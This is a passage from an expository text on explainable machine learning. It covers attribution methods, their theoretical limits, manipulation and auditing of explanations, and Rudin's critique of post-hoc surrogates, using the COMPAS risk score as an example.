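The blur is hard to identify from a heat map because a heat map can show only locations. Even a perfectly faithful map would highlight the background, and the user would probably conclude that the network relies on grass or sky. LIME did better with the newsgroup posts because a reader can see the word "Posting" and recognise it as irrelevant. When debugging with heat maps, it is therefore safer to look for a particular suspected cue than to treat a normal-looking map as a sign that the network uses no irrelevant cues.

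### Features that help without being informative

The tests so far assume that a feature either matters or doesn't. Suppressor variables make this less clear. Suppose somebody weighs people in their coats and also weighs the coats. Let $x_1$ be the reading on the scale and $x_2$ the weight of the coat, and assume that heavier people do not wear heavier coats. The predictor

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$$

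gives each person's weight exactly. The coat's weight alone contains no information about the person's weight, but the predictor needs it to cancel the part of the reading that is due to the coat. For a reading of 83 kg and a coat of 3 kg, the gradient is (1, −1), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (83, −3).

Wilming, Haufe and colleagues think it is a mistake to give credit to a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the class but helps the model remove noise from other features. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), they analyzed a two-feature classification problem and showed that most of the popular methods they examined give such a feature a non-zero score. In their view, users assume that an important feature is related to the target. A doctor who sees a high score for a brain region will look for the disease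 there, but the network may be using that region only to subtract background noise.

As a report on the predictor, however, (1, −1) is correct. Changing the coat's weight does change the output, and an attribution of zero would hide that from anyone checking what happens if the coat scale breaks. I think the only mistake is to infer that a feature is related to the target because the predictor uses it, which the attribution doesn't support. When the predictor uses a feature that is unrelated to the target, a list with one score per feature can't both give that feature zero for being unrelated and give it a nonzero score for being used.

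Hooker and colleagues ran into the same conflict, apparently without noticing. They checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}.$$

The label depends only on $z$, and $a$ is non-zero for only four features, so they treat the other twelve as uninformative. But the noise $\eta$ is shared by all 16. The best linear predictor has weights proportional to

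$$a - \frac{d^{\top}a}{\|d\|^2 + 0.01}\,d,$$

which are generally non-zero for the other twelve features too, because those features help to cancel $\eta$. They are suppressors. When Hooker and colleagues deleted the twelve first without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and they took this as a sign that the simple deletion test is misleading. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features started to go. Yet the original predictor really did rely on the twelve. The simple test was at least partly right about that predictor, and ROAR was right about the data.

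### Models that predict alike

A Rashomon set is a collection of models that make almost the same predictions in different ways. The lender's surrogates for people with equal income and credit history scores were an example. Choosing between such models is one of the more practical uses for an explanation, so a test of whether explanations can distinguish them would be useful.

Rawal and colleagues argue that common ways of grading explanations would discourage this. For a linear model, researchers often treat the coefficients as the right answer and check whether an attribution has the same signs and order. By this test, a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 has the same right answer as one with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, although the second model relies relatively more on its second feature.

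A proposed score called AXE does not require a known right answer. It takes the $n$ features that an explanation ranks highest for one person and finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone. It then uses the model's outputs for those people to predict its output for the first person. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct. AXE does not create inputs, so it avoids the impossible records that are a problem for LIME.

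The researchers tested AXE on lending and criminal justice models that based their decisions on a protected feature, race or gender, but had been altered so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead. They compared AXE with two other scores, PGI and PGU. PGI measures the effect on the output of changing the features an explanation calls important, and PGU does the same for the features it calls unimportant. The researchers wrote competing explanations by hand and checked whether each score ranked those that named the protected feature above the others.

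| Score | Cases in which it preferred a false explanation or failed to prefer the true one |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 of 10 |
| PGI | 3 of 10 |
| PGU | 7 of 10 |

AXE's margin was never below 0.19. Some of PGU's failures were nearly ties, such as 0.481 against 0.479, so counting failures makes PGU look somewhat worse than it was.

This is good evidence that AXE resists a manipulation that distorts other scores. But the experiment did not test whether AXE can distinguish models that use different features, because all the altered models relied on the same protected feature for realistic inputs. It was also unusually favorable to AXE, since one feature was enough to reproduce almost every decision.

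AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, but a feature can predict the output without the model using it. For people with equal scores, an explanation that names income and one that names credit history get the same AXE score whichever of the two the lender uses. A model can also use a feature that predicts its output poorly on its own. The predictor needs the coat's weight, but people with similar coats have very different body weights, so an explanation that ranked the coat first would do badly with $n = 1$. An applicant also couldn't learn what to change from a high AXE score. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that even a positive attribution does not generally mean that raising the feature raises the output.

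## Proofs about what an attribution can reveal

A function of one feature is enough to show how the sign of an attribution can mislead. Take

$$f(x) = x^2 - x$$

at the input $x = 1$, with a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 at equal odds. The output is 0 at the input, −0.16 at 0.8 and 1.44 at −0.8. The two baseline outputs average 0.64, so the attribution is $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +1, so raising the feature slightly raises the output.

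The score correctly measures a different quantity, the output at 1 minus the baseline average. This difference is negative mainly because the output at −0.8 is so high. Integrated Gradients and SHAP must agree here because completeness assigns the whole difference to the only feature.

The straight line $\tilde f(x) = 0.64(1 - x)$ also has an output of 0 at 1 and an attribution of −0.64, but its slope is −0.64. Somebody who knows only the output and the attribution can't tell the two functions apart. To get a slightly higher output, they would have to raise the feature for the first function and lower it for the line.

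### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for a wide range of questions about how a predictor behaves near an input. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Let $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the set of possible predictors for which the answer is yes (for example, "a small increase in this feature raises the output"), and $\mathcal{F}_0$ the set for which it is no. The user has some rule $h$ that takes the attribution $\phi(f)$ and answers yes with probability $h(\phi(f))$. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

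$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big].$$

Sensitivity is the chance of a correct yes for the least favourable predictor in $\mathcal{F}_1$, and specificity is the chance of a correct no for the least favourable one in $\mathcal{F}_0$. Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1 - q$. The theorem says that no rule does better:

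$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

The result applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$, where $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. It is linear if its attribution for a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions.

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible predictors is rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the input and quite differently farther away, so that knowing a function's behaviour near the input doesn't determine the rest. The baseline distribution must put some probability outside the neighbourhood in question.

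The construction is easiest to follow for a predictor that adds up functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. If features that a function ignores get a score of zero, as they do in both methods, completeness and linearity leave only one possible attribution:

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g_j(X_j)].$$

We can give $g_j$ any shape near the input, rising or falling, and then raise or lower it far from the input, at values where the baseline has some probability. This changes the average on the right but not $g_j$ near the input, so $\phi_j$ can take any value. We can therefore construct one function that rises near the input and another that falls, both with the same $\phi_j$. The user's rule receives identical scores for the two, so it returns yes with the same probability $q$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$, which proves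 the theorem.

Deep networks as a class easily satisfy the richness condition. Arora and colleagues proved that every continuous piecewise linear function is the output of some ReLU network, and these constructions need only a few pieces per feature. Linear predictors fail the condition because their slope is the same everywhere. A user who knows that the predictor is linear and knows the baseline can calculate the slope exactly by dividing the score by the input's distance from the baseline average.

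### How often the sign is wrong

The sign of an attribution can also be wrong for a large share of a very simple family of functions. A worst-case theorem can't show this, because it only guarantees that bad pairs exist, and they might be too contrived to arise in practice.

Take the functions $ax^2 - x$. At $x = 1$, with the same baseline as before, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$:

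| $a$ | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.64 | 1 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 7 |

The sign is wrong for every $a$ between 0.5 and 2.78, which is about 31% of the time if $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. In the row for 2.78, the score is zero even though the output is more sensitive to the feature than in any of the rows above it, so the attribution would mislead anyone using it to look for irrelevant features.

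The 31% depends on the family of functions, the baseline and the distribution of $a$, so it is not an estimate of how often the sign is wrong for trained networks.

### What the theorem leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover the gradient, because the gradient is not complete, and that the gradient is by definition correct for infinitesimally small changes. People seldom ask about changes that small, though. At $x = 0.4$, the slope of $x^2 - x$ is −0.2, which suggests lowering the feature to raise the output. A user whose only option is to raise the feature by 0.3 might therefore leave it alone, even though raising it would increase the output from −0.24 to −0.21.

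The same function shows why an explanation that always points in a useful direction can't also be continuous. Below $x = 0.5$, a tiny change must lower the feature to raise the output, and above 0.5 it must raise the feature. A score with the right sign on both sides must either jump at 0.5 or pass through zero there. If it passes through zero, it gives no direction at a point where either direction would raise the output.

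The theorem also applies only to what a user can infer from the attribution alone. A user who can run the predictor again can test the direction instead of inferring it from a score. For the pair of functions above, one more evaluation at 1.01 is enough, since $x^2 - x$ gives 0.0101 and the straight line gives −0.0064. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then querying the predictor about it directly.

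They prove that direct queries work, but the number of queries in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. Trying ten values of one feature while holding the rest fixed takes ten queries, while trying every combination of ten values for ten features takes ten billion. Direct queries are therefore a good substitute for an attribution when an applicant asks about income, but not when somebody wants to know whether any combination of small pixel changes would alter a diagnosis. They also require access to the predictor, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have.

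### Different logits, identical probabilities

An attribution for a classifier can be arbitrary for a simpler reason. The last step of most classifying networks turns one raw score per class, called a logit, into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. The training loss is therefore unchanged too. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and we can choose $g$ freely.

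Suppose the lender's model is instead a classifier whose logits are $\min(x_1, x_2)$ for "approve" and a constant 0.50 for "refuse". The applicant at (0.51, 0.50) has a 50% chance of each, and the gradient of the "approve" logit is (0, 1). Adding $5x_1$ to both logits leaves every applicant's probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of the "approve" logit to (5, 1), so income appears to matter five times as much as credit history.

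*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) did this to VGG19, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. The heat maps computed from the altered network's logits were badly distorted and tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever class the network chose. The maps computed from its probabilities did not change.

This argument requires no assumption about the data or the baseline, and it applies to any network that ends in a softmax. The loss is the same for every $g$, so training doesn't favor a particular one, and in principle the problem can arise without tampering. Explaining the probability, its logarithm, or the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because $g$ cancels in each. Yet explaining a single logit is common. Srinivas and Fleuret list the original saliency maps, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad among the methods that do it.

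The remedy removes this ambiguity but not others. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider the gradient of the loss, which the shift doesn't affect, and add a small, rapidly oscillating term, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 100{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 100. When a network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a small disturbance can swamp any information in the gradient.

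Although logit gradients can be anything, in ordinary networks they often outline the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits partly model what images of each class look like, as well as distinguishing the classes. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to make that implicit model fit the data better and another to make it fit worse. The gradient maps were clearer when the fit was better and noisier when it was worse.

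Srinivas and Fleuret then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least relevant with the average colour and measured how well a single ordinary network still classified the pictures. Maps from the networks with the better fit scored higher on this test than the ordinary network's own gradients. This is a reason to doubt grades based on deleting pixels, since a map from a different network can score higher than the network's own map, probably because it shows more clearly where the object is. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. Where that is unavoidable, they recommend using them only on networks trained to have a better fit or smaller gradients.

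### What an explanation rules out

The results so far show that an attribution can fail to answer a particular question. A more general worry is that it might not narrow down the predictor's behaviour at all. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this worry precise. It first appeared as *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*, and a November 2026 revision changed both the title and the central definition.

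The user starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the predictor might be. Seeing the output at $x_0$ narrows this to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

and seeing the explanation $E(f, x_0)$ narrows it further to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that the functions in the second set can produce fewer combinations of outputs than those in the first. This criterion is very easy to meet, since an explanation passes if it restricts the predictor in even a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$, provided that real inputs sometimes fall there. The earlier version of the paper used a stricter criterion, so the negative results are stronger now.

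If the user knows that the predictor is linear, a gradient passes, because the output and the gradient together determine the whole function. But it fails if the predictor may also have wiggles, however small. Suppose a rating is the same for every income. Four ReLU units can add a zigzag, confined to incomes within 0.0002 of 0.51, that changes the rating by at most 0.0003 but makes an explanation report a slope of 3 at 0.51.

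The general proof works the same way. Given any function that agrees with the known output at $x_0$, and any finite sample of other inputs, we can change the function only in a neighbourhood of $x_0$ that contains none of the sample, so that it has the reported gradient at $x_0$. The changed function fits the explanation and produces the same outputs on the sample, so the explanation doesn't rule out any possible set of outputs on those inputs.

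Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for four types of explanation, including two not yet introduced here, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 0.3 and credit history below 0.5", together with its precision. The precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision. A counterfactual is a changed input that would get the other decision.

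| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
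| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Continuous functions, trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed nearest | | Continuous functions, trees of any depth |

A perfect anchor and a guaranteed nearest counterfactual are informative because each describes a whole region where the decision stays the same. In practice, software stops at a reasonably close counterfactual, without the guarantee that would make it informative.

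The result for SHAP is the most surprising, since Shapley values depend on the predictor's behaviour far from the input. The theorem's version fills in absent features from the data independently of the present ones. Its scores at $x_0$ therefore depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost never contain an input with exactly the applicant's income. A deep tree can have special outputs for that exact income and any outputs at all elsewhere.

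This happens even when the predictor is a sum of one-feature trees. There, SHAP correctly reports how much each feature contributed compared with its average contribution, so it is hard to call the scores unfaithful. But knowing what an income of 0.51 contributed does not restrict what 0.52 would contribute, so an explanation can be correct about one input without limiting what the model might predict for any other.

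Correlated features further limit what SHAP can reveal. Günther and colleagues consider functions of two features that are constant on each cell of a grid and have an average output of zero. SHAP is informative about these functions if the data cover the whole square, but not if the two features are always equal. SHAP also evaluates the predictor on combinations that never occur, such as a high income with a low credit history. Someone could therefore get any scores by altering the outputs there, without changing any prediction on inputs that do occur.

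The negative results hold for any finite number of inputs. A thousand gradients, or an average of a thousand SHAP explanations, rule out no more than a single explanation does, because a separate small adjustment to the function can produce each one.

### Do these conditions hold for deep networks?

The theorems assume tabular data and exactly computed explanations, so images and text remain for later work. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks. A ReLU network's slope can jump from one piece to the next, so the network does not meet the condition under which gradients become informative. Dombrowski and colleagues suggested smoothing the ReLU units to compute steadier maps. This limits how fast the slope changes, but the limit they derived is usually far too large to be useful.

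The proofs apply less clearly to a network of fixed size, because they rely on functions that can fit an unlimited number of points, and such a network can't. The positive results for trees depend on the same kind of limit. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so once the sample has used them all, the tree can't be adjusted any further to fit an explanation. At depth 20, that takes about a million inputs. An explanation that is "informative" in this sense may be of very little use to an applicant. A network with millions of weights can also probably fit more points than any user would ever check.

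The main objection to the framework is that it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Most people would think the zigzag at an income of 0.51 very unlikely in a real lending model. If they are right, a reported slope of 3 is good evidence about nearby incomes, even though it rules nothing out. Günther and colleagues suggest addressing this in future work. They also think uninformative explanations can still help with exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little damage.

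Whether it is reasonable to believe that sharp changes are unlikely depends on the predictor, and the explanation itself cannot justify that belief. The belief may be reasonable for a small lending model. For image networks, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues found that inputs close to ordinary photographs can have very different gradients from them, which is evidence against it.

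The positive results suggest reporting a limit on how fast the model's slope or score can change alongside an explanation. For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, the slope of 1 by itself puts no limits on the output at 1.1. If the slope is also guaranteed to change by at most 2 per unit, the output there must be between 0.09 and 0.11 (it is 0.11). A counterfactual also tells the user more if it comes with its score and a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score is 0.2 past the threshold and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, the decision is the same for every input within 0.02 of the counterfactual. Every ReLU network has such a limit, but someone has to calculate it, and a loose limit would shrink the 0.02 to almost nothing.

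### Auditing explanations from the outside

So far we have assumed that the explanations are honest, but a lender might make them up. Applicants who suspect this could pool their records, decisions and explanations, and check them against one another. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many records this check would require.

These proofs treat an explanation of a yes-or-no decision at $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier meant to imitate the predictor inside that region. An anchor already has this form, with a box as the region and a constant classifier. For the gradient and LIME, the region is implicit and the classifier is linear. SHAP has no obvious region, so the proofs don't cover it.

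The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region that $g_x$ gets wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big],$$

where $\mu$ is now the distribution of real inputs. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above it. The evidence consists of $n$ randomly drawn inputs with their decisions and explanations. The auditor cannot ask about any others.

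The number of people in each region matters most. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, a pool of 10,000 records will contain on average 0.01 others to check it against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality $\lambda$ of an explainer as the probability that a random input falls in its smallest region. They prove that the number of records an audit needs grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, and that an audit with about that many can succeed.

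The lower bound shows that an auditor can't, in general, get around this by combining weak evidence from many explanations, each checked against only one or two neighbours. The proof constructs a family of classifiers for which a few records from any one region give no information about which classifier the lender is using. The auditor learns nothing until enough records fall in the same region.

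The lower bound applies to the worst case. For any auditing method, there is some classifier and explainer on which it fails, and the explainer can be as simple as a box with a constant decision. This holds for almost any data distribution, as long as it isn't concentrated on isolated points. The constants in the proof also make the bound weak. At a locality of one in a million, the number of records it proves insufficient is far below a million. The bound becomes decisive when the regions are extremely small.

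To show that they can be, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. The predictor puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Take a point on the outer sphere and explain it with a linear classifier inside a ball. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much for a straight boundary to separate them. If it is small enough for the boundary to look straight, it contains hardly any data. Either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in its region, or the region contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of the data:

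| Features | Largest share of the data in the region |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in about 20,000 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1.2 billion |

With 100 features and tolerances of 0.01, the lower bound for a locality this small is around $10^{40}$ records.

The spheres are an artificial example, with gaps chosen to suit the number of dimensions, and real data may be easier to audit. For image networks, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the region each explanation covers must be tiny, because a saliency map is so specific to its image that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on any other natural image. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They expect anchors for tables with few features to be auditable, because the anchors method is designed to find rules that cover many cases.

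Auditing is hard largely because the auditor is allowed to see only random records. An auditor who could run the predictor on new inputs drawn from inside a region would need about 740 queries to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. But realistic inputs in that region would be hard to produce, which is also the problem with LIME's sampler. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with more access to the model can audit the explanations, and that groups of users never can. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the predictor's decisions locally, and they could still mislead people in some other way.

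Counterfactuals can also be cherry-picked. A refused applicant might have been approved with a higher income, a smaller loan or a different postcode, and the lender can report whichever of these valid counterfactuals looks best. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), an auditor who has the code, data, model, settings and random seeds can rerun the declared procedure and compare the results. An auditor with only some of these can make partial checks, and one with only the explanations can rarely tell whether they were cherry-picked. The paper therefore recommends prioritising limits on the provider's choices over detecting cherry-picking afterwards.

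## The argument against a separate explanation model

People have to check whether an explanation matches the predictor only because the two are separate. For high-stakes decisions, such as those about health or liberty, some critics think that the separation itself is the mistake. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known version of the argument. By a black box she means a predictor that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or secret, and by an explanation she means a second model that replicates most of its behaviour. Her argument has four steps:

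1. An explanation that reproduced the predictor perfectly would be an interpretable model that does the same job, so nobody would need the original.
2. If people do still need the original, its explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
3. Users can't know for certain which explanations are wrong.
4. They therefore can't trust the explanations, or the predictor either.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the predictor 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, and someone who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

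The last step of the argument goes too far, because a bad explanation of a prediction is not evidence that the prediction is wrong. The step holds only if the user trusted the predictor because of the explanation, which is the use Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for LIME.

### When the outputs differ

An overall agreement rate also hides who gets the wrong explanations. Suppose a lender approves or refuses 10,000 applicants, of whom 200 built up their credit history abroad. A surrogate makes the same decision as the predictor for the other 9,800 and the opposite decision for all 200. Its agreement is

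$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.98.$$

The lender can truthfully report 98% fidelity for a surrogate that is wrong about every member of the group. In general, if overall agreement is $a$ and a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of the applicants, agreement within the subgroup can be as low as $1 - (1-a)/s$, or zero if that number is negative:

| Subgroup's share of applicants | Lowest possible agreement in the subgroup, 98% overall | Lowest possible agreement in the subgroup, 90% overall |
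|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 96% | 80% |

A random sample of 100 applicants has a 13% chance of including nobody with a foreign credit history. Calculating agreement separately for each group would expose the problem, but someone must first think of the right group.

Anyone who can run both models, though, can easily check whether their outputs differ at a particular input. A lender could withhold the explanation whenever the surrogate and the predictor give different outputs for an applicant. The applicant can't make this check, and nobody can make it for a heat map alone, because it has no output to compare with the predictor's.

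### When the outputs agree for different reasons

Withholding those explanations would not answer Rudin's more important objection, that a surrogate can match the predictor's outputs while using completely different features. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race. An explanation generated from the surrogate would then attribute a person's predicted rearrest to his being black. That would be false even if the surrogate predicted the model's outputs well, because the model doesn't use race.

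Rudin thinks that ProPublica, an American news organisation, made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS was biased against black people. Part of the evidence was a logistic regression fitted to 6,172 scores. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the type of charge and whether they went on to reoffend. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the fitted chance of such a score was 26% if he was black and 18% if he was white. ProPublica's news story described this as a test that "isolated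 the effect of race".

Rudin objects that the regression is a surrogate for COMPAS, and a surrogate's reliance on race doesn't show that COMPAS relies on it. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct part of the real formula. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, describes the formula as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales. If that were right, the lowest score at each age should lie on a straight line, because the people with those scores have little or no criminal history to raise them. Instead, the lowest general score fell by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve from the scores, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

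A regression that handles age crudely can attribute to race a difference that is due to age. Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but the published regression sorts defendants into three age bands, which has a similar weakness. On the reconstructed curve, a 30-year-old scores 0.26 points higher than a 36-year-old, but both fall in the middle band, so the regression treats them as the same age. If the black defendants in that band are younger on average than the white ones, the coefficient for race will include some of the effect of age.

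This doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. The regression was also only part of ProPublica's case, which included a comparison that doesn't depend on how anyone models age. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age is just as unfair by this measure, which suggests that the disparity, though real, could arise without race as an input.

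The example is also weaker evidence about deep networks than it may seem. COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if Northpointe published it. ProPublica also couldn't run it on new cases. Someone who can run a predictor can change one answer, keep the others fixed and see whether the score changes. This separates the features the predictor uses from those that are merely correlated with its output, which a regression on past scores can't reliably do.

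Rudin proposes that people stop calling such approximations explanations and call them "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends". "Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with similar records" can be a true summary regardless of how COMPAS computes its scores. Researchers would lose nothing by changing the term, and a defendant who asked for a reason and received a summary would at least know that it was not a reason.

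She also argues that a separate explanation gives developers two models to troubleshoot. Suppose an explanation shows a higher income counting against an applicant. The predictor may really penalise higher income, or the explanation may be wrong, as when LIME's formula gave a negative coefficient to a feature that raises the output. A developer who wrongly blames the predictor could spend days repairing a model that works. Querying the predictor directly will often show how it treats income, but the explanation was supposed to show that already.

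### What certification would require

To certify a predictor is to guarantee that it has a stated property on a stated set of inputs. A lender might want to guarantee, for example, that changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the rating by more than 0.05. Finding a surrogate $g$ that ignores race isn't enough, because the guarantee has to be about the predictor $f$. The lender also needs a limit on the worst disagreement between them. If $|f(x) - g(x)| \le \epsilon$ for every input in the set, and $x$ and $x'$ are two records in it that differ only in race, then $g(x) = g(x')$ and

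$$|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; |f(x) - g(x)| + |g(x') - f(x')| \;\le\; 2\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, race can change the rating by at most 0.04, and the predictor passes.

A separate explanation model normally comes with an average error over some sample, if it comes with any error figure. That average doesn't limit how much the explanation model and $f$ can disagree on inputs outside the sample, which include most records with the race switched and everything else unchanged. Proving a limit for all inputs requires analysing $f$ itself, and someone who can do that can probably prove the property without the explanation model.

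Sampling can support a weaker guarantee. If the surrogate and the predictor make the same decision for each of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, the lender can be 95% confident that they disagree about fewer than one in 1,000 applicants from the same population. But this guarantee covers only their decisions, which the two models may still base on different features.

Owners of a discriminating model can make it look fair under post-hoc explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, conclude that post-hoc methods are structurally unable to certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A rule list that contains only age, sex and prior offences is much easier to certify. Anyone can see that race isn't in it, so changing the recorded race can't change the prediction for any input. (Prior offences may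 still be correlated with race, and reading the rules won't reveal how strongly.)

Finding a fault in a model takes much less evidence than certifying that it has none. If two applicants differ only in race and get different ratings, the model uses race. Rudin accepts that explanations can help find faults. She describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. This looks optimistic given the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues on cues that users did not suspect, but a written word is easier to recognise in a heat map than a faint blur.

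### Incomplete accounts can be true

The argument that a perfect explanation would make the predictor redundant is sound for a surrogate that is supposed to replace the whole predictor. But many explanations have a narrower purpose, and an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, the lender could tell the applicant at (0.51, 0.50), "Raising your income without raising your credit score will not improve your rating." This is exactly true of the lender's model, however much the income rises. It doesn't make the model redundant, because nobody could calculate other applicants' ratings from it.

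Similarly, the gradient of a ReLU network is exact, but only within one linear region. So Rudin's premises show that a readable explanation of a complicated predictor must be incomplete, but it need not be wrong unless it is presented as holding for every input.

Even so, readers may think a partial explanation answers a question that it doesn't. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows how little some attributions help answer the questions people ask. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls explanation without a stated purpose the most important misconception in the field. Unless the purpose is stated, readers can't judge whether an explanation leaves out something that matters.

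Rudin illustrates how an explanation can leave out too much with two saliency maps for one photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels that affect the score, but they don't show why the network chose one class over the other. She adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

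### Explanations as idealisations

Some philosophers accept that surrogates misrepresent the predictor but don't think this is a reason to reject them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues against what he calls the rationalization objection. It holds that an explanation model probably can't give anyone significant understanding of the predictor if it computes a different function and doesn't match the predictor perfectly. Fleisher grants that LIME's models have both faults, but argues that a model can have them and still provide understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from such models.

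His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law leaves out the interactions between molecules, which make hardly any difference at low pressure and high temperature. Leaving them out shows which quantities matter. Physicists use a more complicated equation when the pressure is high.

Fleisher argues that LIME's linear formulas have the same benefits. They are simple enough to follow, and they set the scores of unimportant features to zero, which shows that those features make little difference. They also focus on small changes to the input, the ones an applicant could realistically make. He treats these benefits as evidence of a useful idealisation but not as proof, since a mere mistake can also be simple.

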